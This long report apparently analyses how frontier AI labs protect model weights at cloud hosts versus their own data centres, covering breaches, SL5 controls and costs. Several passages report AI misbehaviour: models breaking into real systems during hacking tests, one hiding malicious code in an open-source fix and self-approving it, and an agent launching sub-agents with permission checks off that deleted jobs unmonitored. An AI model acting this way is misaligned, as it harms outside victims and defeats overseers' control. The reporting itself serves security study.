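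### What Anthropic says about its own limits

Anthropic has published more about which attackers it expects to stop than either of its main rivals has. Its policy no longer lists the attackers in and out of scope, but the list is now in an appendix to its February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic wrote there that its programme protects ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. Its defences should also hold against unsophisticated insiders.

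The exclusions carried over from the 2025 policy. Anthropic said it excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states because defending against them required security investments beyond what it had achieved. Corporate espionage is still on the list of attackers to stop, so it is still unclear whether that includes a host's own espionage team.

The programme covers six kinds of attack: on staff devices, through suppliers, on physical premises, on cloud infrastructure, by gaining higher privileges, and by moving data out. Anthropic said it had tried to align the programme broadly with SOC 2 Type 2, under which an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period, and with two international standards for managing information security and AI. Meeting such standards is useful evidence that a company does what it says, but it does not show whether a determined attacker could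 get through.

Six months later, the August Risk Report still left sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with states that can chain together unknown software flaws, according to rud.is's summary. Anthropic added that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop such attackers. Its claim about other developers is only an informed opinion, because it can't speak with authority about systems such as Google's. Its admission about itself is more credible, because a company selling to banks and governments gains little from understating its security, but narrowing the scope does make it easier to claim success.

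Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the problem to get harder:

- The attack surface grows as new computing comes online at providers whose security is unevenly mature.
- Models are improving faster than defences, so attackers become more sophisticated than the lab can reliably stop.
- Weights become more attractive to steal as the legitimate ways of extracting a model's abilities close.

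The first reason follows from Anthropic's need for computing power. In 2026 the company added SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda to the three large clouds it already used. Anthropic has not said whose security it considers immature, and it may have had other hosts in mind. But each new host brings its own guards, technicians and management software, and Anthropic has to vet them all while hurrying to get the machines running.

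The third reason involves distillation, in which a rival imitates a model without its weights by collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack includes a volume of roughly 10,000 transcripts. The company now shortens some of the model's visible reasoning to make transcripts less useful, and checks customers more strictly. Someone who can no longer easily copy the model through its answers has more reason to steal the weights.

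In mid-2026, Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Fable 5 was for general release, while Mythos 5 was restricted to invited organisations because of its hacking ability. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights, and Fable 5 differs only in having broader filters around it. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore also have Mythos 5. Limiting the number of Mythos 5 customers does not limit the number of machines that hold those weights.

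Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed the August account. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports. It had not done so by the time the August report appeared, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

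### What OpenAI and Google have published

OpenAI's most detailed description of its protections dates from June 2024 and covers its research machines on Azure, not the many machines that serve ChatGPT. More than one person had to approve access to stored weights, the storage used private connections to reduce its exposure to the internet, and machines could send data only to approved destinations. OpenAI also said it had hired a security consultancy to test the environment by attacking it. These controls resemble Anthropic's. However, OpenAI has added several large hosts since June 2024.

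OpenAI's later statements are more general. *OpenAI Warns Its New Models Pose High Security Risk* reports that, in a blog post about its models' hacking abilities, OpenAI listed access controls, hardened infrastructure, limits on outgoing data and monitoring. The list does not mention weights specifically. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI has not published a list of the attackers it does and does not expect to stop, so the December rating cannot be compared with one.

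The RAND levels that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends are targets, so they do not show which level Google has reached. Accounts of the *Financial Times* story give no rating for Google either. The Next Web observed in August that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's disclosures about failures in its safeguards. Anthropic has therefore publicly admitted more weaknesses than Google, but this mostly reflects how much each company discloses.

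### When the provider's part failed

The most serious known security failure at one of the labs' hosts exposed email rather than weights. In May and June 2023, hackers whom American officials associate with China read email that Microsoft stored for 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

The attackers got in with a stolen signing key. When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key so that other services will accept it. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people's accounts, without a password or a second login step. This key dated from 2016 and was meant for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let it open organisations' accounts too. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government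 set up to study major incidents, concluded in 2024 that the two flaws together gave access to essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's cloud email service.

The Board judged that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys in 2021, after a replacement caused an outage. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the theft, with the help of detailed logs that Microsoft then sold only with its more expensive subscriptions. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

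Microsoft was hosting OpenAI's models at the time, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research environment used Microsoft's identity system. There is no evidence that the hackers used the key on anything but email. If it had also worked on storage, the breach would have been much worse for OpenAI, because a forged login token would have made the hackers look like an approved account. Hardware login keys and checks on staff laptops would not have helped, since the hackers would have bypassed the login. A lab that encrypted its weights before uploading them and kept the encryption key with another company would still have had some protection, at least for the stored copy.

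The second intrusion began in late November 2023, when a hacking group that belongs to Russia's foreign intelligence service guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that lacked two-factor authentication. The group used the account to reach a program with broad permissions in Microsoft's own systems, then read the email of senior executives and of security and legal staff until Microsoft detected it on 12 January 2024. Microsoft first said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customers' systems, source code or AI systems. In March it reported that the group had used what it found to access some of Microsoft's source code, but said it still saw no sign that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers.

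This attack is less relevant to weights than the stolen key, because it went through Microsoft's office systems, which a provider normally keeps separate from its cloud. But executives and security staff write to each other about customers, including weaknesses in the customers' set-ups. The group also stole messages between Microsoft and American government agencies. Some of those messages contained login details, which the agencies had to replace.

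Microsoft has also made a mistake as a user of cloud storage, the role a lab usually plays. In 2023 the security company Wiz found that Microsoft's AI researchers, while sharing open models on a public website, had published a link that opened their whole storage account. It exposed 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and internal messages. The link had been public in some form since 2020 and let visitors change files as well as read them, so an intruder could have planted malicious code in the models. Microsoft said that no customer data was exposed. The cloud itself worked as designed, but the researchers had set the link's permissions too broadly.

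### When the lab's part failed

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, according to the *New York Times*, which revealed the incident in July 2024. OpenAI had told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI. Its executives reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual without ties to a foreign government.

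What the hacker took was know-how, though it could help someone who later stole the weights to run them.

In 2026, contractors for outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an Anthropic API key, a code that lets software send requests to the company's models. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological-weapons requests. An outside tip alerted Anthropic in April, and the company ended the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web. Attack Surface AI, which seems to describe the same event, reports that an unauthorised group reached the model on the day its limited release began.

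Anthropic says that the contractors took no weights or customer data and did not breach its core networks. This is believable because an API key lets its holder query a model but not copy it. Two weeks of queries could in principle have supplied material for distillation, though nobody has reported that this happened. The weakness was in software and staff outside the data centre, so better guards or more secure chips there would have made no difference.

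The same platforms had a second weakness. Anthropic wrote that, until April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, which had vetted roughly 50,000 people with access to the platforms. Anthropic has not suggested that this would have led to the weights, and the ten controls that protect the weights apply to different systems. But the weakness does show that Anthropic did not check everyone who worked with its models as carefully as it checked its own staff.

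In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real computer systems on three occasions during tests. The models were meant to hack only simulated targets, but a third party had misconfigured the test environment and left them with internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from one at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. These incidents had victims outside Anthropic, and nobody has reported that a model copied any weights.

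A wrong network setting broke the isolation that the Institute's tests relied on, and labs rely on similar settings to keep weights from leaving. In one test run, rud.is reports, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve it. A similar attack could reach a lab, because labs' training and serving software depends partly on such projects. Anthropic's own approvals would be harder to fake, because they require an employee with a physical key.

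The table sorts the intrusions and exposures by whose part of the defences failed.

| Incident | Whose part failed | What the intruders got | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Provider (identity system) | Email of 22 organisations and over 500 people | No sign of access |
| Microsoft corporate email, 2023–24 | Provider (office systems) | Staff email, some source code | No sign of access |
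| Microsoft researchers' storage link, found in 2023 | Cloud customer (permissions) | 38 terabytes exposed, no known theft | Open models only, as far as known |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Lab | Details of its technology | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Lab and its vendors | Use of the model | Not reached, according to Anthropic |

Five cases are too few to compare the two sides, and three of them come from one company. Microsoft is no longer the only large host, and little comparable information is public about security failures at Oracle, SpaceX or the smaller providers. The Board found that other large cloud companies had controls over their signing keys that Microsoft lacked, so one provider's record may not apply to the rest.

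### Thefts that nobody saw or reported

A thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so a lab might never notice. The known incidents are not reassuring, because in each case someone outside the company whose defences had failed noticed first. A customer discovered the stolen signing key, an outsider told Anthropic about the contractors, and Wiz found the storage link after about three years.

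Anthropic's August report describes an incident that the company's monitoring of AI use missed, on a cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task there. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of other jobs. The monitoring did not cover the employee or the agents, and staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. An agent that only read files would not have caused this disruption, although limits on outgoing data and the central logs might still have caught an attempt to send the weights elsewhere.

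Anthropic says it now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from bypassing permissions, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters. After discovering that the biological filters had been off on its vendors' platforms for eleven months, along with the logging, the company wrote of an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". It was referring to its safeguards against misuse, but the same reasoning applies to the security of weights.

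Decoys are especially well suited to catching theft that would otherwise go undetected. In October 2024 Anthropic said it planned to plant some, including fake model weights, that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. Employees ordinarily have no reason to open these files, so false alarms should be rare. Anthropic called its plans non-binding, and the ten controls it now lists as notable do not include decoys. It may use them without saying so, since disclosing them would help an attacker.

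Companies may also detect a theft and not disclose it. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum went unreported in the news for more than a year, and the state laws don't require a lab to disclose a theft that injures nobody. A host may also have contractual reasons not to disclose one. The Cyber Safety Review Board partly addressed this problem by investigating failures and publishing what it learned, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

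The lack of any known theft is stronger evidence about some attackers than others. Criminals and activists would probably try to sell, ransom or publish a frontier model, and the public would likely hear of it, so the absence of such reports since 2023 is some evidence that they have not stolen one from OpenAI or Anthropic. It is weak evidence about states and rival companies, which would have every reason to run a stolen model privately and say nothing. Anthropic says it can't reliably stop some of these attackers, and whether its promises cover the others is disputed.

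## Would a lab be safer with its own data centres?

A lab would probably not be safer at first with its own data centres. Ownership would remove the host as a possible thief, but the lab would have to learn to do work that it now pays more experienced companies to do. Attackers could still get in through its own staff, suppliers and software. How many hosts hold the weights, and whether their data centres were designed to protect weights, probably matter more than who owns the site.

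### Why renting could help

Some security work costs the same however many customers it protects. Amazon's engineers had to prove only once that the new part of Nitro keeps customers' machines apart, and every customer on its newest machines benefits. A lab that wanted the same protection in its own data centres would have to pay for the whole project, and would also need specialists in security chips, key services and finding unknown flaws.

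Large providers have experience with state attackers. Google has dealt with them since at least 2009, when intruders it traced to China stole some of its intellectual property. Amazon runs separate clouds for the US government's secret and top-secret data. A provider with many customers can also use what it learns from an attack on one of them to protect the rest.

Some cloud providers also design their own hardware. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's review of common security standards, notes that so few companies make AI hardware that buyers have little leverage. A lab that rents TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon deals directly with a company that can change the design. If the lab bought Nvidia GPUs for its own data centres, it would be one of Nvidia's many customers.

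These advantages are strongest for things that a provider designs once, and much weaker for guards, locks and cameras, which every building needs. Providers also choose a level of protection that suits their ordinary customers. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that AI data centres have mostly been treated as ordinary ones, with no security requirements of their own. Gekker and colleagues want public money for measures that no single company can justify commercially. Economies of scale are a good reason to expect rented data centres to resist criminals, but they give a provider little reason to build defences against a state's top-priority operation.

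### Why renting could hurt

Each host brings its own staff, subcontractors and management software near the weights. The usual worry, as elsiejang1 puts it in the blog post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, is that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. The overall risk is slightly worse than that, because every other host adds to it. As an invented example, suppose four hosts each have a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year and a fifth has a 10% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one host loses the weights is about 17%. Dropping the weakest host would cut it to about 8%, while dropping one of the others would cut it only to about 15%. In this example, a lab gains more by leaving its worst host than by improving its best.

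Renting also creates a conflict over who may inspect data and workloads. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma". Users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights protected, and the operator has to defend the site against malicious tenants. An operator would naturally defend itself by inspecting what tenants run, which a lab wants to prevent. The conflict is sharper when the operator develops rival models. A lab that owned the site would avoid this conflict with a host, but it would still have one with its users.

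A lab can rarely inspect a host's building, so it relies on certificates. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the most common standards, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were not written with AI training in mind and leave gaps, such as inadequate coverage of checkpoints. But its review looked at data centres with a single owner and a single tenant, so a lab would face the same gaps in a building of its own.

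### What ownership changes

Nobody has published a comparison of weight security at labs that own their data centres and labs that rent them. The December assessments rated only OpenAI and Anthropic. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier labs were between SL2 and SL3 and some were much lower, but she did not separate owners from renters.

Companies that own their data centres have had serious security failures too. Thiergart cited a Google engineer who, by her account, took more than 500 documents on chip design. Google owned the building, but that does not stop an employee with legitimate access. Microsoft also owned the systems from which hackers read government email in 2023. Neither case involved the weights of a frontier model, so they show the kinds of failure that ownership does not prevent, but not how often they happen.

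A lab with its own data centres would still face risks from its suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson recount that in December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. A lab that installed it would have been exposed whether it owned or rented its machines. Hardware carries the same risk, because a lab that owns its data centres buys from the same factories as a cloud provider, usually in smaller quantities. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the purchase of Chinese components.

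A lab that owned its data centres would also be responsible for running them. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly. Technicians therefore go in and out constantly, and someone has to vet and watch them. Someone also has to protect the firmware, including the firmware on the small controllers that staff use to manage servers remotely. An attacker who alters firmware can keep control even after the owner reinstalls the operating system. A lab without this experience would probably hire contractors, which would bring outside staff back into the building.

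Owning its data centres does protect a lab against theft ordered by a host's executives. This protection is worth little to anyone who thinks such a theft very unlikely, as Karnofsky did for current models. It will be worth more for models that can automate AI research, since Anthropic's own recommendations for these do not rule out rival companies as attackers. But a lab that owns its data centres also loses an outside check, because it judges the security of buildings it runs itself.

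### What the SL5 standard asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that the SL5 Task Force published in March, is the most detailed public plan for resisting attacks by the most capable states, and it can be used to see which protections depend on the building. It specifies 43 controls in ten families. All but one are adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, which high-security organisations already use. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It aims to let labs reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

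The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and the few programs that need them. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if every other defence fails.

The draft does not specify which controls a tenant could apply. The table sorts them by who would have to act, and a few could go in more than one row. Vetting, for example, is in the first row because a lab can screen its own employees, but it needs a contract to screen a host's employees.

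| Who has to act | Controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The lab alone, on rented machines | 12 | Two-person approval; running only approved code; screening outside data for attacks; vetting the lab's staff |
| Suppliers, under contract | 19 | Security features in accelerators; checks for counterfeit parts; vetting of suppliers' developers |
| Whoever designs the site and its network | 12 | Double entry doors; shielding; limits on outgoing data; no outside connections |

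A tenant can apply **two-person approval** without its host's help. If an engineer wants to copy a checkpoint to another enclave, two people must authorise the copy, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest of the draft's five staff clearances. The lab can enforce this by splitting the key so that neither person can decrypt the file alone. Anthropic already requires a second person's approval, so it would mainly need to add the clearance and the split key. But the control applies only to people who request access through the lab's systems, so it doesn't cover a host's technician who opens the server.

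**Accelerator memory that the host machine cannot read** has to come from a supplier. The draft requires the accelerator itself to control which parts of its memory the rest of the server can read, with no way for an administrator to override it. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not yet meet this requirement, because their isolation depends on protections in the server's main processor. The feature has to be designed into the chip, so the buyer must ask for it years ahead. A lab that rents chips has to write the requirement into its hosting contract, and the host has to pass it on to the chip maker. The draft also requires contractors to impose the same terms on their subcontractors, which in a chain such as the one in Nueces County means several companies. Before accepting a delivery, the buyer tests a sample of chips to check that they isolate memory correctly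 and reject unsigned firmware.

A lab with its own data centre would need the same features from the same chip makers. It could negotiate with them directly, but with less buying power than Google or Amazon.

Some controls, such as **shielding**, need a purpose-built site. Computers give off faint radio signals, from which a skilled attacker nearby may work out what they are processing. The draft requires shielded rooms and, for machines that process the weights, shielded racks that weaken signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power by a factor of ten billion. The rooms follow the construction rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies keep secrets. They have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, no windows unless safety codes require them, and double doors that control entry. Even encrypted cables between buildings must run through hardened or alarmed conduits. A host could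 hardly add all this to a hall full of other customers' servers, so it has to be planned before construction.

None of the 12 site controls requires the lab to own the building. A provider could build a site to the same specification and rent it out. The provider would have to manage the machines from inside the site, because the ban on outside connections would cut off its usual remote systems. Large providers can run isolated sites, as Amazon does for classified data, but there is no public evidence that Amazon's sites meet SL5.

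A lab can reach lower security levels without a new building. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls, also adapted from the NIST catalogue, which RAND judges a lab could put in place step by step within six to 12 months. Anthropic's Kentucky campus will take roughly a year or more from lease to opening, so a lab still short of SL3 would get there faster by improving the security of the machines it already rents.

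### The middle course

A lab can get much of the benefit of owning data centres while still renting them, mainly by using dedicated buildings, controlling its own encryption keys, obtaining audit rights, and keeping its most capable models at fewer sites.

A dedicated building removes other tenants and lets the lab choose its doors, cameras and shielding before construction, but the landlord's staff would still be near the machines. Anthropic's sites with Fluidstack are custom-built for its own workloads and could work this way, though neither company has said what level of protection they will have. Thiergart and colleagues thank Fluidstack's security chief and senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft. Their contributions don't imply endorsement, but they do suggest that the companies know what such a site would need.

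If a lab keeps its encryption keys outside the host's systems, stored copies of the model weights are protected even from the host. A running model also needs confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed. That protection can fail against someone who physically opens the server, so the lab must also be able to find out who opens it.

A lab can check its host's security if the contract gives it audit rights. A useful clause would let the lab, or a firm it chooses, visit without notice, simulate attacks, and see door records and repair histories. The host would also have to vet technicians to an agreed standard and report any suspected theft quickly. The NIST catalogue, on which the SL5 draft builds, lists what such a contract should contain, including the evidence a supplier must provide and who is responsible for what. Anthropic can leave its Google and Amazon contracts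 only over a material breach that the supplier fails to fix, so a security clause is much stronger if the contract defines a serious lapse as a material breach.

Auditors need a standard to check against, and AI data centres don't have a common one yet. NIST is still writing its guidance. Guo and Tomlinson cover the computing systems and leave the building, the power and cooling equipment and the staff to a related project. Until that work is finished, a lab could write RAND's SL3 list into its contracts, or follow the Foundation for American Innovation's advice to start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and document where AI hardware needs something different. Audits will always be better at finding carelessness than at uncovering a plan that executives have agreed to hide.

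The cheapest measure may be to keep weights at fewer sites. RAND (2024) urged labs to gather all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems, and judged this feasible within a year. A lab could serve its smaller models from every host and keep the most capable one at two or three of the best-protected sites. This works only if the models have different weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reportedly have the same weights, so confining Mythos 5 to a few sites would do little to protect them while Fable 5 ran everywhere.

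### What it would cost

Researchers normally test an idea quickly by changing some code and running it again. The SL5 draft bans this inside weight enclaves, where all code must pass testing and be signed before it runs. Experiments that don't touch the protected weights can run elsewhere in the network with fewer checks, but fine-tuning and research on the model's internal workings can't. Offices connected to the network must meet the same building rules as the data centres, so a team in San Francisco would work in a sealed room without phones or wireless devices. Thiergart said in 2025 that dividing information as strictly as government programmes usually do would reduce the industry's productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move next to a data centre in the desert.

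Rosen made a similar point about the two labs in December, saying that stronger protection would slow them down. For a company in a close race, the delay may matter more than the price of the equipment.

Guo and Tomlinson describe how companies now train one model across several data centres because a single site can't supply enough power and cooling. Microsoft links its sites with dedicated fibre-optic cables for this purpose. The SL5 draft, by contrast, requires each weight enclave to fit in one building, bars any network from joining two enclaves directly, and requires any transfer above the speed limit to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this rule may make training across sites impossible. They speculate that sites could instead exchange results once a day by physical delivery, and they invite evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be safe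 enough to relax the rule.

The protected network also has no public connections, so a model inside it can't serve customers over the internet. The draft is mainly meant for a lab whose models do most of its AI research. At that stage, according to the draft, a model's economic value will come increasingly from this internal work. Until then, a lab that adopted SL5 would have to give up sales of the protected model. RAND's design for secure inference sites would allow some outside use for narrow purposes, through hardware that passes data in only one direction.

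Even the milder option of using fewer inference sites would slow answers for distant customers, make a failure at one site affect more customers, and prevent the lab from running its best model on some scarce accelerators.

Thiergart and colleagues give no cost estimates, and no lab has published one for SL5. The staffing rules require two cleared people in every protected area. If repairs keep an area busy around the clock, that is 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees before allowing for holidays and sickness. A lab would need that many for each such area, and would also have to pay for shielding, special network equipment and vetting. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments in its cloud contracts, so new buildings would add to its costs for years before they replaced any of its cloud spending.

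World Journal reports that security experts blame the labs' weak protection on cost, competition and too little government involvement. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Gupta. A requirement that covered every American lab would reduce the competitive disadvantage of tighter security, because rivals at home would have to slow down too, but foreign developers could still gain a lead.

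## Who pays for the security, and what do the published figures show?

A standalone lab pays for most of its host's security work through its cloud bill. The cloud provider treats guards and security chips as costs of its cloud business and recovers them in the price of computing. The lab records the whole payment as computing, so its accounts don't show the part that covers security. Discounts and investments can shift part of the cost back to the provider. Outsiders can't tell how large any of these sums are, because nearly all the security figures the companies have published measure something else.

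### How a guard's wage ends up in the lab's bill

In an invented example, a provider spends $30 million a year guarding a site that earns $3 billion a year in rent. A lab that rents a third of the site pays $1 billion, of which about $10 million covers the guarding. If the lab ran its own site, it would hire the guards itself and could report their wages as security spending.

Anthropic's computing costs include fees to cloud providers, data-centre rent, equipment leases and energy, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). From January to September 2026, computing and related infrastructure accounted for $18.8 billion of Anthropic's $34.5 billion in operating expenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). The other $15.7 billion probably includes the pay of Anthropic's own security staff, along with researchers' salaries,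 sales costs and donations.

OpenAI's accounts look similar. Its audited statement for 2025, which the writer Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified, shows costs of $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that close to half of that went to Microsoft. Some of that money paid for Microsoft's guards and security engineers, but the accounts don't show how much.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has presented this dependence as an advantage. At an Amazon event in 2024, he said Anthropic could offer customers security beyond the levels it controls because "we have a partner to provide the others", as CIO Dive reported. He also said Anthropic's own safeguards would be no good if someone compromised the cloud layer.

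The size of a bill is a poor guide to how much security it pays for, because prices also depend on chip scarcity and contract length. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion, about half of its computing bill, on short-term capacity that cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year deals. A guard's wage presumably doesn't depend on whether the tenant stays for six months or ten years, so security was probably a smaller share of the short-term payments than of the multi-year ones.

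There is also no single correct way to divide the cost among customers. A data center guard protects every tenant in the building, and splitting the guard's wage by revenue, floor space or electricity use would give different answers. At Google, Anthropic's payments help cover the cost of security engineers who also protect Gemini, a competitor to Claude, and Google's other income helps pay to protect Claude.

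If a long contract fixes a lab's price until the 2030s, the provider pays for any extra guards or better locks unless the contract lets it pass the cost on. A provider that can't pass the cost on would have a financial reason to resist the lab's later requests for stronger protection. The labs haven't published these terms, so how their contracts divide these costs is unknown.

Cloud providers charge separately for some security. Amazon charges a dollar a month for each key a customer creates in its key service, plus small fees for using the key. Until the 2023 email theft, Microsoft charged extra for the detailed logs that helped expose it. A lab could count these charges either as security spending or as part of its cloud bill.

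Customers of a managed model service pay for the security of the provider's copy of the model through the price of the service. Anthropic records the fees that providers keep as a sales cost, which makes them even harder to recognise as security spending. According to Hindustan Times, its spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026, mostly because of these fees.

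OpenAI's oldest arrangement works much the same way. In October 2023, OpenAI said that it distributed the weights of its most capable models only to Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Microsoft could pass the cost of protecting its copy on to Azure customers.

### Discounts, credits and circular investment

When a cloud provider rents machines to a lab for less than they cost to run, it pays for part of the lab's security. Cloud credits, which let a customer use computing without paying for it, have the same effect. In November 2023 the news site Semafor reported that a significant part of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI was cloud computing rather than cash. Under that arrangement, Microsoft supplied the guards and engineers along with the machines, in return for a claim on OpenAI's future profits.

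Cash invested in a lab can also return to the investor. In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff reported that the partnerships of Microsoft, Amazon and Google with OpenAI and Anthropic required the labs to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's own cloud. Critics call such deals circular.

Anthropic's filing shows how much its cloud providers are investing in it compared with what it must spend with them. Hindustan Times reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Daily Sabah reports at least $13 billion invested and up to $20 billion more committed. Both add up to $33 billion, so the outlets probably differ only over whether Amazon has already paid $5 billion of it. The full amount would cover 30% of the $110 billion that Anthropic must spend with Amazon. Google has committed up to $40 billion,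 about a third of the minimum Anthropic must pay it. Microsoft has committed up to $5 billion, about 11% of its minimum.

Security still costs Anthropic something when Amazon's investment funds it. Suppose Amazon buys $1 billion of new Anthropic shares and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's machines. Amazon gets its cash back, less the cost of running the machines, and owns a little more of Anthropic. The other shareholders own a little less, so they have paid for the computing and security with part of the company. Anthropic still records a computing expense of $1 billion.

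The provider bears part of the cost only if it overpays for the shares or undercharges for the computing. Outsiders can't check whether it does either, because the prices are secret. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic recorded a loss of $10.4 billion in nine months, mainly from assets and liabilities in its financing agreements with partners. This suggests some of the value exchanged in these deals is recorded outside the computing bill.

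Owning shares may also give a provider a reason to spend more on security than it can recover from the lab. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), reports value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at its stock market listing. Amazon's stake of roughly 9% would then be worth $135 billion to $180 billion, more than the minimum that Anthropic must pay it for computing over ten years. A theft that halved Anthropic's value would cost Amazon far more than better security. Amazon therefore has a reason to prevent theft by both outsiders and its own staff, but this incentive is weaker for hosts that own no shares, such as Lambda and Nscale.

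### What the companies have published

The figures below are the main ones the large providers and the two labs have given for security spending or staffing. None of them is the cost of protecting model weights.

| Company and date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, August 2021 | $20 billion over five years | Security in its products, and security products for sale |
| Google, August 2021 | $10 billion over five years | Its security programmes, software supply chains and open-source software |
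| OpenAI, June 2023 | $1 million | Grants for outside projects that use AI for defence |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Almost half of its security chief's time | His own estimate of the time he spent on protecting weights |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | About 8% of the company | People who work "directly on security" |
| Microsoft, September 2024 | The equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers | Security work across the whole company |
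| Anthropic, spring 2026 | Roughly 150 product engineers | Temporary move to security, reliability and privacy |

The two large sums come from President Biden's August 2021 White House meeting with company leaders. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the $20 billion would advance the company's "security solutions". Microsoft sells many of these, including software that filters email or detects intruders on office computers. Its security sales had passed $20 billion a year by January 2023, while the pledge averaged $4 billion a year. Much of the pledge could therefore be ordinary product development, which customers pay for and has little to do with guarding a data centre.

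Google's pledge included $100 million for outside foundations that work on open-source security. It did not specify whether acquisitions counted. If they did, the security company Mandiant, which Google bought in 2022 for $5.4 billion, would account for more than half of the pledge. In 2025 Google agreed to pay $32 billion for Wiz, the company that had found Microsoft's exposed storage link. Both businesses mainly protect customers' systems, and buying them does not add guards at Google's buildings.

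Both pledges expired in August 2026, and neither included an audit or a promise to account for the money. The pledges show what the companies planned to spend, in categories each company chose for itself.

Amazon made no comparable pledge at the White House meeting. It offered free security training to the public and free login devices to some AWS customers, but did not put a price on either. Its accounts include a large expense called "technology and infrastructure", which combines servers, research and engineers' pay without separating out security. Of the providers, Amazon has the best public evidence that its staff cannot reach a customer's data, but it gives the least information about what that protection costs.

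Microsoft's figure of 34,000 engineers is the largest for staffing and the easiest to misread. It comes from the Secure Future Initiative, which the company started in November 2023, a few months after the theft of government email. Microsoft later explained that it meant the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, or about 31,000 years of work. The figure counts the time that engineers across the company spent fixing weaknesses, in products that range far beyond the cloud, rather than the staff of a security department.

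Some of this work helps protect hosted weights. Microsoft moved the keys that sign login tokens into dedicated hardware that replaces them automatically, which addresses a cause of the 2023 theft. It also removed 5.75 million inactive tenants, the separate areas that organisations have in its cloud. Russian hackers had got in through an old test account in a neglected tenant. These fixes help protect every Azure customer's files as well as OpenAI's weights, so their cost can't sensibly be assigned to OpenAI alone.

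### What the labs have published

Anthropic has given three figures, all about people rather than money. Jason Clinton, then its chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file" (the weights), and that the company put more security resources into this than into anything else. Anthropic had roughly 300 employees then, and Clinton's small team covered everything from data security to physical security. His remark shows that protecting the weights was an early priority, but it can't be converted into a budget, and Anthropic is now many times larger.

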